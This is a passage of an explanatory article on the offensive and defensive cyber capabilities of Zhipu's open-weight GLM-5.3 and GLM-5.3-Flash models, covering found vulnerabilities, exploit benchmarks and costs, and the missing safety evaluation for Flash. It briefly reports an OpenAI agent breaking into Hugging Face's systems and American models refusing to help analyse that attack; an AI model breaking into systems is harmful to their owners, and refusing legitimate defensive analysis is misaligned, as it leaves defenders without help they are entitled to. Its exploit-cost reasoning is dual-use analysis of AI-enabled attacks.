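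The 2,436 flaws found in Zhipu's trials are the best evidence for the defenders' side. Axios reports that some were in the Linux kernel, which most of the internet's servers run on. Zhipu sent them to China's national vulnerability databases so that the software's makers could prepare fixes. It isn't clear how many have been fixed, and press reports differ on how serious they are. Axios calls more than 1,000 of them critical or high, while ChinaTechNews calls them medium to high.

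People also have to check the possible flaws that a model finds. According to noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks*, the paper that introduced CyberGym reports 759 crashes that led to only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities, or about 84 crashes for each one. Zhipu counts only verified flaws, so somebody has already checked them. A volunteer who scans a project with GLM-5.3 might have to do the checking alone.

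Hugging Face provides a stronger example for the defenders. When an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate, because the safeguards of American models had made them refuse to help analyse the attack. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, expects GLM-5.3 to be a boon for defensive work because it costs less. Even Fasano and colleagues, who conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, accept that it can also help defenders.

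OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is less worried. When GLM-5.3 launched, he called the spread of strong cyber capabilities inevitable. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models.

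It weakens the prediction of immediate disaster but is limited evidence about the longer term, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with Zhipu, and investigators often can't tell which model wrote a piece of code. Attackers do use open models. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source agents, and Japan's institute cites attackers who installed an open model on cloud machines they had taken over. Neither account names GLM-5.3.

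Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings in October.

### What is known about GLM-5.3-Flash

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the larger model. Zhipu doesn't seem to have published a safety evaluation of GLM-5.3-Flash, and the model's launch table has no cybersecurity test. The model card doesn't supply these results either. A Hugging Face user who copied the card's scores pointed out that the technical report it cites dates from February and describes the original GLM-5, so the report can't contain results for Flash.

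No one appears to have explained why Flash needed no delay. TechNode simply reports that Zhipu released the model and its weights together. We can only guess at the reason. Zhipu may have tested Flash privately and found it less capable, or it may have reasoned that six days of public use as Ox Alpha had revealed no serious problems. The second argument would be weak, because Zhipu could monitor the trial but can't monitor downloaded copies.

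Flash's other scores don't settle how good it is at writing exploits. It is almost as good as GLM-5.3 at ordinary programming, and Zhipu says GLM-5.3's cyber skills grew as the company scaled up its post-training. But the two skills don't always go together:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| ExploitBench | 32.2 | 54.4 | not published |

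Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are equally good at programming but differ greatly in their ability to develop exploits. Flash's ability probably depends largely on whether it was trained on the same cyber tasks as GLM-5.3, which Zhipu hasn't disclosed.

The only direct result comes from Anthropic, which reported that Flash had put together a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to a September 2026 article on the French news site Le Fil IA. The article is an automated summary of a report in The Decoder and doesn't mention how many attempts failed or whether the flaw was already known.

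Flash's tokens are so cheap that $20.40 pays for a lot of work. It would cover nearly 190 of the programming sessions used earlier to compare prices, at 2 million input tokens each. The same work would cost about $180 on GLM-5.3, or eleven times what Japan's institute spent on the average task. So Flash probably needed a long run or many attempts. That would make it less skilled than GLM-5.3, but the lower skill wouldn't protect anyone, since an attacker can afford many attempts at these prices.

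A single success shows that Flash can do this kind of work, but not how often. Running it on ExploitBench would give a much better idea of its success rate. If Flash used as many tokens as GLM-5.3 did in the Japanese test, running all 41 tasks would cost about $76. Nobody seems to have published such a test, although by early September people had downloaded Flash nearly five times as often as the model Zhipu held back.
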